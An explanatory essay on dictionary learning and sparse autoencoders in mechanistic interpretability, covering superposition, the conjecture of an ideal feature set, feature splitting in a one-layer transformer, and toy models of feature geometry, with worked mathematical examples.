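# Dictionary Learning Without a Size Limit and the Structured Superposition of Concepts in Neural Networks

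## Features, superposition and the unlimited dictionary

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of parts small enough for a person to understand. For each input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activation vector, which later layers use in their own computations. A language model's layers produce one for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, so researchers treat its activation vector as a point in a 512-dimensional space. It is hard to turn such a point into a statement that a person can check, such as "this text is in Arabic script".

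Dictionary learning, a popular approach, searches a large sample of activation vectors for recurring directions and writes each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary holds, and changing that number changes the dictionary. In 2023 a team at the AI company Anthropic conjectured that one ideal set of features underlies all these dictionaries, and that the method would return it if the dictionary's size were unlimited. Whether the conjecture is true affects how seriously to take any single dictionary. It also bears on a hope in AI safety that researchers could one day list everything a network represents.

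### Neurons, directions and superposition

The obvious part to study is the neuron, a single number in the list, and in image networks this sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond cleanly to curves. But another neuron in that network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic, and knowing only that one of them is active tells you little about the input.

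A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, and it need not correspond to any one neuron. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction in activation space, which may involve hundreds of neurons. The activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The hypothesis covers only how features combine to form the vector, and detecting a feature may take any amount of nonlinear computation. Elhage and colleagues never found a definition of "feature" that satisfied them, but they mostly had in mind a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network.

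A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the directions must overlap, and this is superposition. Its cost is interference: when one feature is active, a reading taken along an overlapping direction picks up part of it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, use a small case with three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

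$$\mathbf{d}_1=(1,\,0),\quad \mathbf{d}_2=(-0.5,\,0.866),\quad \mathbf{d}_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

The dot product of the activation vector with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 2, the vector is $(-1,\,1.732)$ and the three readings are −1, 2 and −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the interference and leaves the right answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 2, the vector is $(1,\,1.732)$ and the readings are 1, 1 and −2, so the two active features read at half their true strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and no method can distinguish the resulting vector from one produced by an input with no features.

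Superposition therefore works to the extent that features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues quantify this for two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension, each present independently with probability $p$. A ReLU readout recovers a share $1-p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 99 per cent at $p=0.01$ but only 67 per cent at $p=0.25$. A linear readout never recovers more than half.

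Neurons can, however, be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles in a layer of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees can make each neuron respond to both features, yet the features still do not overlap and the layer loses no information. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one context, the average prediction loss, which training minimises, is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires on two, the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two contexts, even though there is no superposition.

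In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1, the source of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata mainly blames the architecture, and adds that weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. The essay reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the argument to very large language models as a working hypothesis. If it is right, it may be better to study the neurons themselves, and much of the case for dictionary learning goes away.

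### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning runs the sum backwards. The researcher has only the activation vectors and looks for a set of directions such that

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset (the bias), each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a unit vector, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active element $i$ is on this input, which should usually be zero. The learned elements are called latents. Some papers call them atoms or features, but latents should be distinguished from the network's own features because whether the two match is in dispute. The number of latents is the dictionary size, or width.

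With the three directions above and a bias of $(1,\,1)$, the activation vector $(0,\,2.732)$ decomposes as

$$(0,\,2.732)=(1,\,1)+0\cdot\mathbf{d}_1+2\cdot\mathbf{d}_2+0\cdot\mathbf{d}_3$$

The three directions add up to zero, so activities of 1, 3 and 1, or of 5, 7 and 5, give the same vector as 0, 2 and 0. Sparsity is the only reason to choose 0, 2 and 0 over the others.

Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in general. The usual substitute is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce activation vectors. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder computes the activities and the decoder rebuilds the vector:

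$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. In the small example, let the rows of $W_e$ be the same three directions and let $\mathbf{b}_e$ be zero. The encoder subtracts $(1,\,1)$ and computes readings of −1, 2 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns the original vector.

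Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over all the activation vectors in the sample. For a single vector the loss is

$$\sum_j (x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2\;+\;\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first sum, over the numbers $x_j$ in the vector, is the reconstruction term, which measures the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second, the L1 term, adds up the activities, as a trainable substitute for counting the active latents. In the example, both 0, 2, 0 and 1, 3, 1 reconstruct the vector perfectly, but their penalties are $2\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so the sparse answer has the lower loss. The directions must have length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every activity and doubling every direction, which would leave the copy unchanged. The researcher sets $\lambda$, and a larger value gives fewer active latents but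 a worse copy. Some later SAEs instead enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the $k$ most active latents.

Bricken and colleagues used an SAE partly because it scales to billions of activation vectors. Their second reason was that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE has much the same form as a layer of the network, so its ability to read features should be similar.

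### How researchers score a dictionary

Nobody has the true list of features for a language model, so researchers use indirect measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats the quality of an SAE as how well its latents match meaningful features, and benchmark scores as proxies for that quality. Four measures are common.

The simplest is $L_0$, the average number of latents active per input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the dictionary reproduces:

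$$1-\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average vector. A dictionary can do well here and still lose something important, because a small component of the vector may have a large effect on what the network does.

The share of loss recovered tests that effect directly. The researcher runs the network with the reconstruction in place of the real activation vector and sees how much worse its predictions become. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, define the score as

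$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

with $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the intact network, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ the loss with the vector set to zero. If those are 3.0, 3.4 and 5.0, the dictionary recovers 80 per cent. The figure tends to flatter, since a network with a whole layer zeroed is a very poor baseline. Some researchers put in the average vector instead of zeros, and their percentages are not comparable with the rest.

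The auto-interpretability score is about meaning. A language model sees examples of text on which a latent fires, writes a short description, and then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in new text. Bricken and colleagues scored the correlation between predicted and actual activity. A later convention, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes out, counts correct yes-or-no predictions over $M$ test sequences:

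$$\frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M}$$

A prediction is correct if it matches whether the latent fires anywhere in the sequence, so 14 correct predictions out of 20 give a score of 0.7. This score is not equivalent to 0.7 on the other scale. Shi and colleagues point out that a latent can score well under either rule even if the network does not use it. They also cite an audit in which the yes-or-no version had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8, which makes small differences between dictionaries hard to trust.

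### The conjecture and its three claims

In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents tend to replace one broad latent from a smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. After observing this in a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary's size were unlimited. They added that these true features often come in groups of similar features, which the network holds in "very tight superposition". A dictionary of ordinary size covers roughly the same features with fewer, less specific latents.

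If the conjecture is true, the choice of dictionary size matters less than one might fear, because a small dictionary summarizes the ideal one. But the conjecture combines three claims, and some can be true while others are false.

*The set of features stops changing as the dictionary grows.* Past some size, extra latents should represent nothing new. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could in theory reconstruct everything and explain nothing. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, similarly points out in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that such a dictionary could learn one latent for every data point. The claim therefore has content only if it means that the set stops changing while the dictionary is still far smaller than the data. Bricken and colleagues saw that this could fail if a network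 represents some quantities along a curve or a surface. No finite list of separate directions describes such a shape uniquely, so there would be no correct number of features.

*The set belongs to the network.* Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Activation vectors carry over correlations from the text the network reads, so some latents may reflect the text instead. The method itself can also produce latents. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary may learn the nine combinations as separate latents instead of the six features. The L1 term encourages this. If "red" and "circle" are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$ for two latents but $\sqrt2\,\lambda$,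 about $1.41\lambda$, for one "red circle" latent pointing between them. The nine latents might look interpretable and appear in every training run, so repetition alone cannot establish that the set belongs to the network.

*Related features sit in tight clusters.* This revised the earlier picture from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which features pushed each other apart until they were spread roughly evenly. Lack of room is a poor explanation for the clusters. By the Welch bound, some pair among $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, that is about 0.04, which is hardly any overlap. Bricken and colleagues favoured the explanation that clustered features have similar effects on the output. Several features that fire on full stops in different contexts would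 all raise the probability of a space and a capital letter next, so they would need similar patterns of neuron activity. They also considered that related features tend to be active together. Either way, the result would be structured superposition, in which the angles between features depend on their meaning, their co-occurrence or their effect on the output.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a dictionary could settle on a fixed set of latents that only reflects the training text. Latents could also keep splitting indefinitely even while they cluster tightly around some continuous quantity.

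### Why a complete list would matter for safety

Machine learning mostly measures average behaviour over a sample of inputs. A safety claim such as "this model will never deliberately deceive" covers every input, including ones that no tester thought of. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests that researchers could enumerate over a complete set of features, and so reason to some extent about all of a model's behaviour. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

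Elhage and colleagues had explained the reasoning in more detail the year before. With a full list of features, a researcher can make and check claims about every feature. They did not expect to show that a network has no feature for deception, since any network that models the world will probably represent unpleasant things in it. It would be more useful to show that no such feature takes part in certain computations. The list might also expose dangers that nobody thought to look for, because it would include even features that nobody had guessed existed.

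All this depends heavily on the conjecture. If the set never stabilizes, no list is complete, and if the latents reflect the data or the method, a statement about all of them doesn't describe the network. Clustering matters for a more practical reason, which is that a list of millions is usable only if it is organized. Reconstruction also matters, because the part of the activation vector that a dictionary fails to reproduce could contain a feature missing from the list.

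Smith doubts that even a complete list of features would be enough. Smith considers it well supported that networks represent many things as directions, but much more speculative that they represent everything this way, with a meaning for each direction that a person can grasp in isolation. A program may contain a loop counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or the output and makes sense only to someone who understands the program. A chess network may use a collection of small circuits to implement the rule for how a knight moves, with no single direction for the rule, so someone reading the list of features would not find it. This seems right, so the conjecture could be true and still fall short of what the safety argument needs.

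Two of the leading teams have meanwhile moved towards nearer-term goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Google DeepMind's team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team had long aimed mainly to decompose networks fully into interpretable components, but now puts more of its effort into work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

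## A one-layer language model decomposed with larger and larger dictionaries

The conjecture came out of an experiment on a one-layer transformer, which Bricken and colleagues regarded as roughly the simplest language model that nobody understood. Transformers are the standard design for language models. In this one, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then a block of 512 neurons processes each token's vector. The model was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text with a lot of code and scientific writing.

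The researchers hoped that such a small network would have few enough features that they could train a dictionary large enough to cover them all. Each latent's effect is also easy to see in this network, because only a rescaling and a linear map come after the neurons. A latent therefore has a nearly linear effect on the logits, the network's scores for every possible next token. Multiplying a latent's direction by the output weights gives its logit weights, a list of how much it raises or lowers each token's score.

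The team trained SAEs on about 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons. The main series of dictionaries ran from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the detailed analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of those, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens, which leaves 3,636 that fired more often. One of the researchers rated a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means the rater could not form a hypothesis.

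When a reconstruction from 4,096 latents replaced the layer's real activity, the network kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to predicting text. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues present the higher figure as an example of what more latents or a weaker sparsity penalty can achieve, but elsewhere they describe the main series as sharing one penalty, so the improvement is probably due to size. The 32-fold increase in latents reduced the missing share almost fourfold, from 21 to 5.5 per cent. The 79 and 94.5 per cent figures are both overestimates, as the paper's appendix acknowledges, and a transformer trained from scratch with a small block of neurons can reach similarly high percentages.

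Individual latents provide better evidence that the network uses them. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which one latent fires, and 98 per cent of those on which it fires strongly. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the network became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When they held it at its maximum, the network generated Arabic-script text. An SAE learns only from activation vectors and has no information about these effects, so they are hard to explain as an artefact of the method. No neuron matches this latent, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

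### How latents split

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an email attachment, as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fires on all base64 text. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together cover base64 text, with one firing mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two predict almost the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to further digits. This is because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have joined two adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a lone digit is not a digit.

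The remaining base64 latent had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They decoded the strings on which it fired most and found stretches of readable ASCII text, which did not appear in the top examples for the letter and digit latents. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, so it is a small example of the benefit that Elhage and colleagues hoped to get from a full list of features. The 16,384-latent dictionary has many more latents for base64.

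Latents for the word "the" also split as the dictionary grows. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the scores of general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has several narrower versions, which raise the scores of more specialized words: "dataset" and "classifier" for the machine learning latent, "quotient" and "subgroup" for the abstract algebra and topology latent, and "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" for the gravitation and field theory latent. A still larger dictionary has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

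To trace which latents descend from which, Bricken and colleagues compared the latents' activity rather than their directions. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two latents' activities on the tokens where one fires, then on the tokens where the other fires, and kept the larger value. A narrow latent that fires only where a broad one does can therefore score highly, even though the broad one also fires on many other tokens. They linked pairs scoring above about 0.4.

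Latents merge as well as split, so the resulting diagram is not a tree. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for "the" in technical writing and another for machine-learning text in general. A larger dictionary's latent for "the" in machine-learning text would then have two parents. The small dictionary therefore summarizes the larger one less neatly than a table of contents would, since every entry in a table of contents belongs under one heading.

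### From splitting to an ideal set

Larger dictionaries have more latents for the same context, these latents draw finer distinctions, and similar latents have similar directions. Bricken and colleagues inferred from these observations that the fine distinctions were in the network all along, and that a dictionary with too few latents ends up with one latent for each tight group of features.

That would follow from the geometry. If two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9, a single latent midway between them reproduces 95 per cent of the squared length of either, compared with 50 per cent if they were at right angles. A dictionary with too few latents therefore loses little by merging features with similar directions, while one with spare latents can still reduce its error by separating them.

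This picture explains two results that had looked like bugs. First, small dictionaries contain many latents that fire on every instance of one token, such as the "P" at the start of "Pattern", and on nothing else. The network doesn't need neurons for this, since it can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without them. Larger dictionaries contain many "P" latents, which fire in different contexts and affect the output differently, so the single "P" latent looks like a group of features collapsed into one. However, the researchers matched it to the narrower latents by inspection, not with their similarity measure. Second, three latents seemed to do the same job for base64 because the dictionary had split a group of features into separate latents.

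If this is right, researchers could start with a small dictionary for an overview of a large model, then use a larger one for the details.

Splitting alone is weak evidence for this, because the training objective can also cause it. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with only two underlying features, on which a dictionary with 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

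Bricken and colleagues took seriously a related worry that the network might have one feature for "the" and another for physics, which the L1 penalty then combines, much as in Smith's example of the coloured shapes. They suspect that the network itself has combined features to some extent, because separate ones would limit its predictions. With separate features, the boost to "Lagrangian" after "the" in a physics text is only the sum of the boosts from "the" and from physics. A combined feature can add something extra when both are present. This is a good reason to expect that training produced combined features, but the splitting data do not test whether it did.

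It is also unclear whether the finest latents are the ones worth having. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, full stops and commas. Each of these may be easy to interpret, but the network might also use the general concept of a punctuation mark, which the larger dictionary no longer contains. An ideal set of only the narrowest features would also omit this concept.

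As the dictionaries grew, rarer latents kept appearing, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that they had not found all the features of even this tiny network. This is compatible with a finite set of features larger than their dictionaries, but also with there being no finite set.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from three months later, describes an earlier attempt on even simpler networks, which had 16 to 64 neurons per layer and classified handwritten digits. If such a network had exactly 200 features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly up to about 200 latents and then level off. The team looked for this "elbow" and did not find one. A low error required either a dictionary comparable in size to the dataset or many active latents per image. The latents often looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit and had sensible effects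 on the output, but they could also have been clusters of similar images. Anthropic adds that the language-model work had followed the same pattern, with many interpretable latents but no clear evidence that they were the true features or that the team had found them all.

### Why similar latents have similar directions

A two-dimensional map of the directions from the three smallest dictionaries in the series shows tight clusters for base64, Arabic script and many other contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspected that directions cluster more because they have similar effects on the output than because they are active together.

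The base64 latents support the idea that features can have similar directions because they have similar effects on the output. The letter latent and the digit latent fire mostly on different tokens, so being active together can hardly explain why their directions are similar. But they predict nearly the same tokens, and similar patterns of neuron activity can produce those predictions. The toy networks of 2022 included features that tended to be active together, but nothing that corresponded to shared effects on the output. This may be why superposition looked less dense and less structured in them than in the language model.

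However, similar effects do not require similar directions. The 512 neuron activities are reduced to 128 numbers before the output, so quite different patterns of activity can have exactly the same effect. The argument shows that clustering would be convenient, but not that training has to produce it.

Tight clusters also make latents harder to tell apart. In the SAE, the encoder weights for the three base64 latents point further apart than their decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues interpret this as a way to reduce crosstalk, so that one kind of base64 text does not activate the latent for another.

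Later evidence for the output account comes from a transformer trained to predict the next move in random taxi rides through Manhattan, which Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They averaged the activation vectors at each of 4,516 intersections and subtracted the overall average, which gives a direction for each intersection without dictionary learning. They then sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which moves are legal there. For 91.4 per cent of intersections, the direction is closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other. This figure is slightly inflated because each intersection counts towards its group's average. When the researchers clustered the directions without using the groups, the clusters agreed more closely with legal moves (0.574) than with location on the map (0.192), on a scale where 0 is chance and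 1 is perfect agreement.

A taxi is only ever at one intersection, so this is hard to explain by features being active together. Beckmann and colleagues also noted that the arrangement makes interference less harmful, because when the network confuses two intersections, they usually allow the same moves and the next move is still legal. Location also matters somewhat. Among pairs of intersections with the same legal moves, the average cosine similarity is 0.290 for the closest fifth and 0.213 for the most distant fifth.

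The taxi result has a limitation that also affects the latents for "the". An average over visits to an intersection contains everything the network represents there. If the network has a separate feature for "north is legal", every intersection with a legal move north will share that component, and the directions will cluster even though no narrow features are packed together. The experiment is good evidence that similar outputs go with similar directions, but it does not distinguish a cluster of separate features from a few shared ones.

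### The same latents in a second network

Bricken and colleagues trained a second network with the same design on the same text, but with a different random seed, so its weights started from different values. They then trained a matching set of dictionaries on its activation vectors and looked for latents that fire on the same tokens in both networks. They could not compare the latents' directions, because the seventh neuron in one network has no particular relation to the seventh neuron in the other.

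The Arabic-script latent's best match in the second network is also clearly an Arabic-script latent, with a correlation of 0.91 across about 41 million tokens. The latents for DNA sequences and Hebrew each have a match at 0.92, and the main base64 latent has one at 0.85. The researchers chose these examples partly because they are easy to analyse. Across all 4,096 latents in the dictionary, the median correlation with the best match is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some of that gap may exist because each latent has about eight times as many possible matches as a neuron.

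Latents that fire at similar times do not always have similar logit weights. The logit weights of the Arabic pair have a correlation of only 0.23. Two latents for an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE have activations with a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to interference. Both journal latents strongly raise the score of the full stop that comes next, and their effects on thousands of implausible tokens hardly matter. When the researchers counted only effects on the tokens that came next in the text, the similarity of two latents' effects closely matched the similarity of their activations.

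The match makes it unlikely that the typical latent is an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence that the latents reflect the network itself, because both networks learned from the same text and the same method produced both sets of dictionaries. The team's control with shuffled weights addresses part of this problem. Where latents lack a good match, the two networks may have learned different features, or the two dictionaries may have split the same features differently.

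A more powerful method would not necessarily resolve these doubts, because it might recover features that the network cannot access. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because of this worry. The conjecture does not specify an algorithm, so the result might depend on which one is used, even at unlimited size. A strong enough algorithm could include features in the "idealized set" that are present in the activation vectors but useless to the network. A latent's effects on the output are a safer test of whether it belongs to the network, because dictionary learning never uses them.

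## Toy networks whose full list of features is known

Nobody has the true list of a language model's features. A year before the conjecture, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had invented. They knew every feature in advance and could look up the direction that training had given it. Their paper already contains the idea of an ideal set of features. It also describes how features share space, an account that later work has partly confirmed and partly replaced.

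### The imagined larger network

Elhage and colleagues settled for defining a feature as a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They rejected two obvious definitions. One counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The other counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out whatever a network discovers before people do, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps AlphaFold predict how proteins fold.

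The definition suggests that a real network does roughly the same computation as a much larger hypothetical network, which has one neuron for each feature and nearly all of its neurons inactive on any given input. The real network has fewer dimensions, so it represents each feature with a direction instead of a neuron, and interference between features adds noise. If this is right, an ideal dictionary would have one latent for each neuron of the hypothetical network.

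However, the definition doesn't specify how large is large enough. A bigger network might always have one more neuron that represents a new feature, such as "the" in a still narrower branch of physics, and then the list of features would never end. So the definition assumes that the list eventually stops growing, which is one of the things that supporters of the conjecture need to show. The toy experiments can't test this assumption, because the researchers choose the number of features.

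### Why overlapping directions need a ReLU

The input to the toy network is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

$$\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{x},\qquad \mathbf{x}'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b})$$

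Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. Both steps use the same matrix, which leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers set:

$$L=\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Suppose first that there is no ReLU. The bias can take care of the averages, so what matters is how close $W^{\top}W$ comes to the identity matrix, which would restore everything perfectly. For independent, equally important features with variance $v$, the expected error is

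$$v\,\|I-W^{\top}W\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Since everything passes through $m$ numbers, $W^{\top}W$ has rank at most $m$, and the squared distance from such a matrix to the identity is at least $n-m$. A network can reach that minimum by giving $m$ features a dimension each and dropping the rest, so packing in more features never gives a better result. Sparsity does not change this, because it only changes $v$, which multiplies every option alike. When some features are more important than others, the linear network keeps the top $m$, and that is what Elhage and colleagues observed.

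The ReLU changes the calculation. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two on-off features share a single dimension, and each is on with probability $p$. If the network represented only one feature and always output the other as off, the expected error would be $p$. If it represents the two in opposite directions, it errs only when both are on and cancel, so the expected error is $2p^2$. At $p=0.01$, sharing lowers the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002, but at $p=0.6$ it raises the error from 0.6 to 0.72, so sharing is worthwhile only for sparse features.

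Something similar holds for larger networks. When features are very sparse, most inputs with any active features have only one. On those inputs the ReLU removes all negative interference, so it adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well. The remaining problem is mostly one of packing, in which training pushes directions apart on the surface of a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare it to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere.

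When a network represents five features of declining importance in two dimensions, their arrangement depends on how sparse they are. If the features are dense, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and does not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, the four most important form two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, the network represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

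The switches between such arrangements are abrupt. Elhage and colleagues mapped them for two features in one dimension and found that the extra feature is either absent, shares the dimension, or takes it over. Tom McGrath added a fourth outcome with an exact calculation in a comment on their paper. As Shi and colleagues describe it, when both features are important and not very sparse, a network without a bias can give them nearly the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each, even though they are independent.

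### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room a feature gets, the 2022 paper defines its dimensionality:

$$D_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\|W_i\|^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\|W_j\|^2\cos^2\theta_{ij}}$$

Here $\|W_i\|$ is the length of $W_i$, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. The denominator measures how much all the features, including $i$ itself, project onto feature $i$'s direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1.

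In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a cosine of 0.309, and two more at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.809. The denominator is

$$1+2(0.309)^2+2(-0.809)^2=1+0.19+1.31=2.5$$

so each feature has a dimensionality of $1/2.5=2/5$. The five together account for exactly the two dimensions available. (In the trained networks the vectors are slightly longer than one, to make up for the negative bias.)

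Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. As sparsity increased, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at one and then at one half over a wide range of sparsity, rather than shrinking smoothly. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
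|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions contains many such shapes in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes do not interfere. This explains why 3/5 is missing. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere settle into two triangular pyramids joined at the base, which would give an average of 3/5. But three of the features in that arrangement form a triangle, with 2/3 each, and the other two form an opposite pair, with 1/2 each, so the points appear at 2/3 and 1/2.

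Since the 400 features are identical, their meaning cannot determine which of them share a shape. The shapes are a solution to crowding and are not yet structured superposition. Elhage and colleagues also suspected that the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and partly peculiar to their toy model.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains much of it. They trained 3,200 toy networks, each with 1,024 features and $m$ dimensions, where $m$ ranged from 16 to 512. In nearly all of them the features' dimensionalities added up to about $m$, the largest total possible. They then proved that if the total is exactly $m$, the features divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame. A tight frame covers its subspace evenly, meaning the squared readings of a unit vector in that subspace add up to the same total whichever way the vector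 points.

The proof compares each feature's dimensionality with its leverage score. Dimensionality can never exceed the leverage score, and the leverage scores always add up to $m$. If the dimensionalities also add up to $m$, the two must be equal for every feature. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this happens only if each feature lies entirely within one group's subspace.

All the shapes in the table are tight frames, but so are many other arrangements. The theorem determines the shape only when a group has one more feature than it has dimensions, as in the triangle and the tetrahedron. Ivanov and colleagues also found a little slack in the sparsest runs, where some features spread across several groups. They have checked the condition only in toy networks.

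The shapes also depend on the loss and the activation function. Shi and colleagues describe a 2022 toy model by Scherlis and colleagues with a quadratic activation instead of a ReLU. It tends to form one large block of overlapping features, where the ReLU network forms small shapes. So we can probably infer little about language models from the particular list of fractions, but the even use of space may be more general.

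### Features that occur together, or never

Real features are not independent. For example, an image that contains fur is more likely to contain ears. To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues made sets of features that are always present or absent together, but whose strengths are independent.

When there was enough room, training put the features of a correlated set at right angles to one another. This happened even in networks that were crowded overall, so each set taken alone had almost no interference. With less room, the features of a set ended up side by side. Opposite directions would be the worst choice, because two features that always occur together would cancel each other. When there was too little room even for the side-by-side arrangement, the network merged the features. For two features $a$ and $b$, it kept only the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, their principal component, and lost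 the difference between them.

The clearest example has three correlated pairs in two dimensions. When the features are very sparse, the six directions form a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features become denser, the two directions in each pair gradually merge into one. This matters for the conjecture because no dictionary of any size can recover the difference between $a$ and $b$ once it is gone from the activation vector. The network's list of features can therefore be shorter than the list of properties in its data.

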